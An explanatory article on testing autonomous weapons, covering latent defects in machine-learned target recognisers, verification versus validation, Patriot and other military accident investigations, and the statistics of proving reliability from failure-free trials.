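# Testing autonomous weapons: finding hidden defects and checking that laboratory results hold in the field

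## What testers of an autonomous weapon have to show

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets United States policy on these weapons. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

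The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the target. If a pilot chooses a ship and fires a missile that homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous. A weapon that picks the ship on its own is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can break off the attack.

The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range, since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but when more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. A gun like this does not need machine learning, because engineers can write rules that identify an incoming missile by its speed and its course toward the ship.

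Horowitz's newer example is a hypothetical air-to-air missile that switches on its seeker after launch, searches for a target with a computer vision algorithm and steers into whatever the algorithm identifies. Nobody can overrule it once it has left the aircraft. A small drone that recognises its own targets would work in much the same way, but in a harder setting. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see such weapons working, and a country road with farm traffic is much messier than open sky.

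Before an armed force puts an autonomous weapon into service, testers have to show that it will do what its commanders intend. Above all, they want to rule out unintended engagements, the Pentagon's term for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Testers therefore need to know whether the weapon contains a latent defect, a fault that has not appeared because nothing has triggered it yet. They also need to know whether the weapon's performance in the laboratory predicts its performance in use. Passing every test does not settle either question, because the tests may have missed the trigger or differed from conditions in the field.

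### Written code and learned behaviour

Most software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a review for the Pentagon, gives the example of a weapon that engineers might want to be unable to fire while its turret is still rotating. A programmer can write that condition in a few lines of code. If the gun fires during rotation anyway, an engineer can trace the program's steps, find the wrong one, correct it and check the correction. In a large program the search can be very difficult, and sometimes hopeless, but the mistake is somewhere in the code.

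Engineers build a learned component from thousands of example pictures, each labeled with what it contains, rather than by writing down what a tank looks like. A training procedure adjusts the weights of a neural network, a very large set of numbers, until the network's outputs match the labels. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that the exact patterns on which the outputs depend come from the training data as well as from the design and the code. So when the component labels a tractor as a tank, there may be no error in the code to correct. Engineers can change the examples and train the network again, but this shifts weights throughout the network, including weights behind answers that used to be right.

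Testers call a part like this a black box component because they can observe its outputs but can't easily tell from its design or code why it produced them. The guidebook's example is a vision component in a driverless vehicle that triggers a stop whenever a certain shade of red appears, whatever the shape. It would appear to work perfectly on a test route where the only red things are stop signs.

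Haugh and colleagues describe the trained link between input and output as looking "much more like an intuition or hunch than like reasoning". An engineer can print out every weight in the network, but it takes many tricky steps to get from a list of the weights in layer 17 to the statement that the system seems to recognise cats by their ears and colouring. A wrong output also has more possible causes than it used to. Haugh and colleagues point out that engineers have to tell coding errors apart from inadequate algorithms and from bad training data. Testers therefore also have to check that the training examples represent what the system will encounter in operation and that the labels are correct and complete.

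### One drone, from data set to software update

Suppose an army orders a small drone that circles over an area, recognises enemy armoured vehicles with its camera and dives on them without anyone approving each attack. In the specification, the army requires the drone to recognise an armoured vehicle from a kilometre away and to stay inside a boundary that the commander draws before launch. The specification also outlines the operating envelope, which is the range of conditions in which the drone is meant to work and in which tests must show that it does. For this drone, those conditions are daylight, moderate wind and no snow.

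The contractor gathers photographs of armoured vehicles from proving grounds and exercises, where tracks have churned the ground to bare brown earth, and photographs of tractors and lorries from farmland in summer, among green crops. Engineers train the recogniser on most of the pictures and test it on the rest, where it scores very well. Nobody has noticed that brown earth and armoured vehicles nearly always appear together, and that the trained network's output now depends partly on the soil. The test pictures have the same pattern, so testing on them cannot reveal the problem.

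**Simulation.** The software then flies thousands of virtual missions in a few days, which is inexpensive and reveals many ordinary faults. But the virtual countryside uses the same photographs, so its tractors also stand among green crops. Simulated flight is also limited by the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the physical world.

In a bench test, engineers connect the real camera, processor and flight computer on a table and feed them recorded signals. Parts that work separately can still fail when connected. The Department of Defense guidebook describes how delay, noise or poor calibration in one part can spread to everything downstream, and warns that testers who supply only ideal inputs will overestimate what the system can do.

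In the range test, the drone flies over a controlled range where the targets are old armoured hulls on bare earth, and the vehicles to avoid are a few civilian lorries parked on a concrete apron. It hits the hulls and leaves the lorries alone.

All testing up to this point is developmental testing. It takes place during design, often in laboratories, in simulations and on controlled ranges, and aims to find and fix faults. Operational testing comes next. Typical users try the system under realistic conditions so that evaluators can judge whether it works in its mission.

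**Operational test.** Ordinary soldiers launch the drone from a ditch, in a hurry and wearing gloves. They find that the boundary is easy to draw wrongly on the small screen, a problem no engineer had noticed at a desk. The trial takes place in a military training area in June. A usage profile, which lists how often each kind of situation occurs in a test programme or in actual use, can help describe what the trial leaves out. The test programme so far has included no tractors on ploughed soil.

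**Fielding.** Officials review the evidence, which may be presented as an assurance case (a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use). They approve the drone, and a unit takes it to a farming region in October, when farmers are ploughing. The drone now faces distribution shift, which is a difference between the data or conditions a system was built and tested on and those it meets in use. It gives a tractor on brown earth a score above the threshold for attack.

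**Software update.** The contractor adds pictures of tractors on ploughed land, retrains the recogniser and sends out new weights. If testers check only the tractors, they learn that one error is fixed, but not how retraining affected the rest of the recogniser's performance. The Department of Defense directive requires further testing of changes made after the initial operational test, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. The Pentagon traditionally finished each stage of testing before starting the next. Its guidebook now describes testing as a continuum from early research until well after fielding, because software updates may arrive weekly or even daily.

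The drone's history also shows the difference between verification and validation, which people often confuse. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, while validation is checking that a system, or a simulation, is right for its intended use in the real world. The drone passed verification because it found armoured vehicles at a kilometre, as the specification required. The specification didn't cover what else might look like an armoured vehicle to a camera in October.

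Specifications are hard to write even for systems much simpler than an autonomous weapon. The guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that has to avoid objects in its workspace while picking up a tool. Engineers without experience of autonomy may write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, but the tool is itself an object. If they instead list the objects to avoid, the list cannot include everything that might turn up. Testers who verify the arm against such a specification, however carefully, will not learn whether it is safe to stand next to.

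### Where hidden defects and field performance meet

The tractor error is relevant to both of the testers' questions. The fault was in the drone from the day training ended, so it was a latent defect. Only field conditions triggered it, so the laboratory score also failed to predict performance in use.

A weapon can have a hidden defect even when its laboratory results hold in the field. Suppose that a programmer mishandled the change from western to eastern longitudes, so the drone loses the boundary of its patrol area whenever that area straddles the Greenwich meridian. This latent defect is in the code and would make the drone misbehave in simulation exactly as it would over real ground. A single simulated mission across the meridian would reveal it, but the testers never ran one.

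A test result can fail to hold in the field even when the weapon has no hidden defect. On a clear day at the test range, the drone recognises a vehicle from a kilometre away, but in the damp, hazy air of the farming region it manages only 600 metres. Every engineer on the project knew that haze shortens the distance. Looking for bugs will not correct the figure from the test range, so testers have to measure the distance in haze.

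The tractor case is harder than the other two because a tester has to think of the right combination (a particular vehicle, on a particular soil, in autumn light) before there is anything to simulate or measure. Guessing is a poor method when, by the guidebook's estimate, the possible combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. Latent defects in learned components may tend to be of this kind, because training and laboratory testing usually draw on the same data, and whatever is missing from that data is missing from both.

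### The work the operator used to do

The October mission might have ended differently with a human at the controls. An operator would have seen on the camera that a man was ploughing a field. In haze, the operator would have flown closer before deciding, and with mud on the lens would have turned back. A specification for a remotely piloted drone includes none of this, because soldiers don't need to be told how to recognise a tractor.

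Haugh and colleagues observe that testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety, both in the field and on the test range. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the human operator of a traditional system observes the conditions and adjusts the system to achieve its objectives safely. An autonomous system has to do both itself, so the tests must cover both, across all the conditions that a person would have handled unprompted. Responsibility for safety also moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

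Human operators are an imperfect safeguard. According to the guidebook, the department kills several people in accidents every year even with highly trained operators. The guidebook also says that in missile defence the time to respond may be too short for a person to judge anything, and that operators may trust a system blindly or refuse to trust it at all. But an operator working independently of the software can catch errors that the software cannot, and without an operator, those errors have to be found in testing.

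Runtime assurance uses a simple, separately checked monitor that takes over when a complex controller is about to break a set limit. On a drone, the monitor could be a short piece of hand-written code that compares the drone's position with a boundary and turns the drone around in time. This works for limits that can be stated as numbers, but not for a rule such as "do not attack farmers", because the monitor would have to rely on the same recogniser whose mistakes it is meant to catch.

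Operators also change what a weapon is used for. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out techniques for doing so with the GBU-12. Soldiers with an autonomous drone will also think of new uses and may want to send it out over snow or after boats. A bomber crew could try a new technique and adjust as it went along, but with the drone, testers will probably have to show whether a new use works, and they may first hear of it when a unit is already asking for it.

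## Accident investigations: defects that testing had missed

In the Gulf War of 1991, soldiers used the US Army's Patriot air defence system in ways its designers had not expected. It was designed to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe, and to move on after a few hours so that the enemy could not find it. In the Gulf, crews parked it beside airfields and ports for days at a time and used it against Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew more than twice as fast as its original targets. They also switched it to an automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in this mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A Patriot in automatic mode behaves much like an autonomous weapon, and official investigators have published findings on several Patriot accidents.

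### The clock at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire. Army investigators blamed its computer, and a congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, to check. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to one conversion in the software.

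When a Patriot's radar picks up something that could be a Scud, the computer predicts the region where the object will appear next, called the range gate, and filters out anything outside it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last radar detection. The clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, so the program multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. A binary computer cannot store one tenth exactly because its binary digits never end, just as the decimal digits of one third never end. The Patriot did its arithmetic in registers that held 24 bits, and it dropped the rest.

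If one of the 24 bits holds the sign, the stored value is about 0.0999999046 instead of 0.1. Each tick of the clock therefore came out short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. After 100 hours of running, the error had grown like this:

- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 ticks × 0.00000009537 seconds = 0.3433 seconds
- 0.3433 seconds × 2,000 metres per second = 687 metres

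These results match the figures that GAO published for different running times.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,700 metres a second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large for the system to track a Scud. Patriot officials told GAO that it could not do so once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

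A long run without a restart, combined with a very fast target, triggered the failure. Against an aircraft at 1,500 miles an hour, the speed the designers had in mind, the clock error built up over eight hours would move the gate by only about 18 metres. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so a unit that shut down and moved every few hours would have cleared the error without knowing it was there. Testers who shared the designers' expectations had no reason to leave a Patriot switched on for four days. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to find out whether running the system for long periods caused any other problems.

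Israeli users had noticed the drift two weeks before the attack. They attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. American commanders also had portable recorders but did not use them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. The project office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But its officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long, and they never worked out from the Israeli data when tracking would fail. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

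Army officials attributed the delay to wartime transport. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, puts more weight on the distance between the people who wrote the software and the people who used it. The second explanation accounts for more of what happened. Transport may explain why the software arrived late, but a message telling crews to restart every few hours could have been sent without an aircraft.

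The GAO auditors examined the program themselves instead of relying on the Army's account. They read it in assembly language, a form of code close to the machine's instructions, and found the instructions that caused the error. They then repeated the key calculations to check that the correction worked.

### Two aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait, 2003

The Army had upgraded the Patriot by the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

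The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry, which named eight contributory factors.

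Two of the causes look most like latent defects. The first was the programmed description of an anti-radiation missile, which was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. A friendly jet descending on its way home could match it. The second was a fault in the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which military aircraft carry to answer a coded radio signal and show that they are friendly. The Tornado's IFF did not answer, most likely because its power supply had failed, and some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The combination of a silent IFF and a descent that matched the missile profile triggered the accident.

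Ground crew had tested the Tornado's IFF before the engines started, and it passed. The board found no firm evidence that the IFF answered any signal during the mission. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have helped, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

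The American investigation's public conclusion was narrower. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) attributes the misidentification to the failed IFF and reports no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British findings are more useful to a tester because a working IFF would have saved this Tornado but left the broad missile description in every Patriot computer.

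After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The officer wanted only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, making the launchers ready caused the system to fire. The interceptor's seeker, which switches on near the end of the flight, picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

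US Central Command gave a different account. Its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), says that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because the others agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch. The summary does not explain how operators confused a jet with something much faster. *Machine Failing* gives a possible explanation. When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks", or false missile trajectories. If this happened, the agreement between the batteries was very weak evidence of a missile, because their own radars had helped create the false track. But the two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, conceded that for the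 2003 incidents there was often "insufficient data" to establish exact causes.

Testing had missed less in 2003 than in 1991. *Machine Failing* quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had already revealed the risk of Patriots mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or taught operators about it. The Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that the encrypted IFF's poor performance in many training exercises had never led to a robust fix. The ghost tracks are a better example of a defect that tests could miss, because they required several radars working near each other, so a trial of one battery could not have produced them.

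Engineers had also designed the automatic mode for conditions very different from those over Iraq. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There would have been few friendly aircraft at that height to hit. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30 days in which the Patriots engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties per missile. The Defense Science Board judged the largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for this war. Tests with many incoming missiles and few other aircraft would have had the wrong usage profile, but the public findings do not describe the pre-war tests in enough detail to show how far this was true of them.

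Accounts differ on how much difference better testing could have made. Hawley regards the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when the parts of a complex system interact in unexpected ways. *Machine Failing* accepts that this may fit the ghost tracks but argues that most of the IFF problems were well known and preventable. The Tornado evidence favours *Machine Failing*. More trials would not have helped an organisation that was not acting on the results it already had. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

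### The gun at Lohatlha, 2007

On 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns in a row, 20 metres apart, were firing at ground targets at the South African Army's training centre at Lohatlha. According to the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), the gun on the far right stopped and technicians repaired it. When the crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired a burst along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

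Lekota told parliament that all eight guns were in manual mode on the day of the accident. In this mode the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrel in place. The gun also had an electric mode, in which a computer kept the barrels within set limits. Early press reports had described the weapon as computerised and out of control, and one blog post was titled *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*. The technology news site ITWeb reported that the defence force was looking into a possible software glitch.

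The military board of inquiry concluded that the defect was mechanical, a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive (Semono, *Lekota*, 2008). Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. It is less clear what caused the failure, because the gun swung just after a repair but the findings that Lekota announced do not connect the repair with the break.

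Two days before the accident, another battery had carried out the same exercise with eight guns, each of which fired between 500 and 800 rounds successfully. Those rounds, at least 4,000 in total, gave no warning about the pins. Someone would have had to open the guns to find the defect. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and according to Lekota the manufacturer had not reported the failure to South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and a new operational test before the army accepted the guns again.

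In *Software acquitted* (2008), Engelbrecht reported that both the board and the police had ruled out software and human negligence as causes. Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, disagreed about negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which would have kept the gun from turning outside a safe arc and would have cut its electrical and hydraulic power.

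The mechanical explanation is much stronger, because the physical damage to ten guns is hard to explain as a software fault. Still, a broken selector linkage might have left the motor connected while the lever showed manual. Something must then also have commanded or powered the motor, so the accident could have involved both a mechanical and an electronic fault. Settling this would require the board's evidence, which the public has not seen. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* records a later minister's confirmation that the report was complete. It also records the explanation that the matter was too sensitive for the ordinary route and that the chief of the defence force would brief the minister in person if asked.

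Even the length of the burst is uncertain. Lekota's published statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the minister described the same number in one-eighth of a second. That would be at least 120 shots a second from one barrel, which is not credible for a cannon of this size. Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) repeats a first-day newspaper account of hundreds. A recording of the gun's movements and firing commands could have resolved this, and might also have shown whether the motor was running.

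### Why accidents do not give a failure rate

One well-documented accident is enough to prove that a latent defect can survive testing and years of service, and Dhahran does so beyond reasonable doubt because anyone can repeat the arithmetic. Testers can also get good ideas from accidents. After Dhahran, an obvious test is to leave the system running for a week.

Accident investigations are a poor source of probabilities. The Patriot's failure rate in 2003 depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft shot down in 11 engagements, or 18 percent. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent, although in the third an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery after the battery's radar had locked on to the aircraft. Dividing the two shootdowns by the Defense Science Board's 41,000 sorties gives a rate of one in 20,500.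 The board also estimated that there were millions of occasions when one of the 60 Patriot units in the field might have observed a friendly aircraft.

A tester would want to know how often an aircraft with a failed IFF flew towards a battery in automatic mode, and how many of those aircraft survived. Nobody published these figures, and probably nobody could have compiled them. Similar data are missing for 1991. Other batteries had the same defect and may well have run for more than 20 hours when no Scud came their way. They would have failed in the same way if one had, but nobody investigated them because no failure occurred.

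Defects that kill people are also more likely to be investigated. In February 2007 six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line, disabling navigation, fuel systems and some communications. Wood recounts the episode in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023), relying on a retired general's interview with CNN. The code apparently could not handle the change of date. The pilots got home and engineers soon fixed the fault. Had the aircraft crashed, it would have been one of the best-known software accidents in military history. Wood worries that developers will learn to hide failures if the public punishes them for every one. The unreported pin failure at Lohatlha shows how much harm a missing report can do, whatever the manufacturer's reason for not reporting it.

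Even when an inquiry is thorough, its terms of reference affect the cause it finds. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *Machine Failing* counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Pentagon's 153-page report on the disaster and none to RCA, which developed the ship's combat system. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory first studied whether operators had been alert enough. It then examined 20 years of the system's development and warned against blaming the crews too much. Accident reports will therefore tend to overstate operator error and understate design faults unless somebody re-examines them, as *Machine Failing* does.

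### An accident with no faulty line of code

*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) compares the Tornado case with what might happen now, when the cause of a misclassification could lie in training data and model weights. Suppose the drone in the earlier example attacks the tractor in October and kills the farmer. An investigator would have the drone's weights, just as GAO had the Patriot's program. But the weights contain no instruction that explains the drone's error on brown soil in the way that the time conversion explained the Patriot's clock error.

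With the camera images and the exact version of the network that was on board, the investigator could still rerun the images and reproduce the wrong score. Then they could edit the picture, replacing the ploughed earth with green crops, and see whether the score fell. If it did, and they found the same pattern in the training photographs, they would have strong evidence about this attack.

The drone's investigator still could not state a limit like the Patriot's 20 hours. GAO could calculate the Patriot's error from a few lines of code for any running time, including times nobody had tried. The drone's investigator would know that brown soil mattered in these pictures, but not how much soil, in what light, or whether wet tarmac would have the same effect. Each of those questions would need its own experiment.

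The fault might lie outside the recogniser. Haugh and colleagues point out that a wrong action can arise in how a system perceives the world, how it reasons about what it perceives, or how it selects a course of action. They conclude that without a way to monitor the system's internal states, diagnosis will be "slow at best and impossible at worst". Engineers have to design the system to record those states long before any accident. This is a particular problem for this drone because it destroys itself when it attacks. Unless it has already transmitted its pictures and internal records, the investigator will have only the burnt-out tractor it hit and a copy of the weights to examine.

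## How much a run of successful tests can prove

Testers count successes as well as failures, whereas accident investigators rarely know how often a weapon met dangerous conditions without an accident. If a drone completes 300 test missions without a mistake, testers can therefore calculate an upper limit on how often it makes mistakes, provided that the test missions resemble the ones it will fly in service.

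### The limit after a clean run

Suppose that the drone has the same probability *p* of failing in every mission, and that one mission's result does not affect the next. It then has a probability of 1 − *p* of completing one mission and (1 − *p*)^*n* of completing *n* in a row. A drone that fails in one mission out of ten would complete 29 in a row slightly less than 5 percent of the time. Testers who see 29 missions without a failure can therefore rule out a failure rate of 10 percent or more at the conventional 95 percent confidence level.

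To find the limit for any number of missions, they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had a probability of exactly 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For long runs this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of failure-free trials that testers need.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) |
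|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The 95 percent describes the testing method, not the particular drone. If an army ran 299 trials on each of many types of drone, and every type had a true failure rate of 1 percent, about one type in 20 would still pass every trial.

At 99.9 percent reliability, one drone in 1,000 still attacks the wrong thing, so an army that launches 10,000 drones should expect ten unintended engagements. Showing that the drone is even that reliable takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

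To support a claim of 99 percent reliability, testers need 473 trials if one fails, instead of 299 if none do. They can't repair the fault and continue the count, because the repaired program is a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long run without failure. If a drone's contractor sends out new weights every month, testers would have to complete all 2,995 missions between updates.

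### Failures too rare to wait for

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as airliners, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy of the system would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once they would wait 114 years, and they could still infer very little about the true rate from a single failure.

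Repairing faults as testers find them does not greatly shorten the testing needed to show that a system is highly reliable. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They explain that faults which cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so testers repair those early and spend the rest of their time looking for faults that rarely appear. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testing is unlikely to reveal any one of these faults, but an army running 5,000 copies of the system continuously would encounter it about once a year.

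Engineers have also tried to get high reliability by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this is partly because some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly. If an army bought recognisers from two contractors, both might have been trained on photographs of the same proving grounds, and both might mistake the same tractor for a tank.

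In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did similar arithmetic for self-driving cars. Americans suffer 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drive. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of the 1993 papers. Their results still agree with those papers that nobody can establish a very low failure rate before release by running the system and waiting for failures.

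### A thousand clean tests and a 5 percent failure rate

Testers can at least use the numbers above to see how much testing remains. A mismatch between test conditions and conditions of use is more dangerous, because it can make a small number of tests look like enough.

Suppose that the drone attacks a tractor whenever it sees one on ploughed soil, and makes no other mistakes. This time the test programme includes such tractors in 1 of every 2,000 situations, but in combat over farmland in October they appear in 1 of every 20.

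The testers run 1,000 trials. The probability that none of them includes a tractor on ploughed soil is (1,999/2,000)^1,000, or about 0.61, so the drone will probably pass every trial. If it does, the testers apply the formula and report, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails less than 0.3 percent of the time. In combat it fails 5 percent of the time, almost 17 times the reported limit. If each mission brings one situation, the chance that the unit has attacked a farmer passes 50 percent at the 14th mission.

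The testers' arithmetic is correct, and the drone's true failure rate on the test range, 0.05 percent, is well below the 3/*n* limit. Their mistake is to apply that limit to combat. The formula is valid in combat only if each trial is drawn at random from the situations the weapon will meet there, and the usage profile in the tests doesn't match the one in combat.

Matching the profiles would also have made the defect much easier to find. Testers need 5,990 trials drawn from the test profile to have a 95 percent chance of encountering the trigger at least once, but only 59 trials drawn from the combat profile.

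Testers who can't reproduce the combat profile can sometimes correct for it. They divide the possible situations into kinds, measure the failure rate in each kind separately, and weight the results by how common each kind is in use:

failure rate in use = sum over all kinds of (share of use × failure rate in that kind)

A planner who knows that tractors on ploughed soil make up a twentieth of the combat profile can use this formula to spot the problem before anyone launches a drone. A thousand trials will include, on average, half a trial of this kind. If there are none, the failure rate for these tractors could be as high as 100 percent, which would add five percentage points to the total. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent for these tractors, the testers need 299 trials on ploughed soil without a failure, however many they have already run with lorries on concrete.

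The correction works only if someone has thought to divide the situations by soil and can forecast the conditions of the war. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody could describe what makes an environment likely to cause failures. The forecast can also be wrong. The Patriot's designers expected it to be used in Europe, but it was used in the Gulf War.

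Unlike the roads a car is tested on, an enemy can deliberately change how often the drone meets each condition. An opponent who learns that the drone overlooks armoured vehicles among green crops will cover their vehicles in greenery. A trigger that appeared once in 2,000 tests could then appear in every mission.

### Waymo's miles and a weapon's firings

Driverless taxis have a record that no weapon is likely to match. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in several American cities without a human driver. The company compared its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It found 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure amounts to about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

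The total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it doesn't settle their question about deaths. Their figure assumes that nobody dies, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries. The evidence is strong for injuries, which are much more common.

Waymo collected this evidence by carrying passengers. The company describes the data as retrospective and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready for the road. So Kalra and Paddock were right that developers could not drive these miles before release. Measuring a weapon's failure rate this way would mean using it in combat.

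The record also covers only particular roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) gives the results by city. The crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers' overall, but it was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure came partly from a small sample. It does not contradict Waymo's own data, which cover 21 million miles there by June 2026 and show 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, because injury crashes are a different measure. Still, an official in Austin in 2024 could not have learned much from the overall average.

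Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones had led California's regulators to intervene. A driverless car can be much safer than a person on city streets and still have a defect that only a freeway construction zone triggers. Waymo's cars also drive on roads that the company has mapped in advance, as analysts pointed out in Quartz (2026), whereas armies can seldom map a battlefield beforehand.

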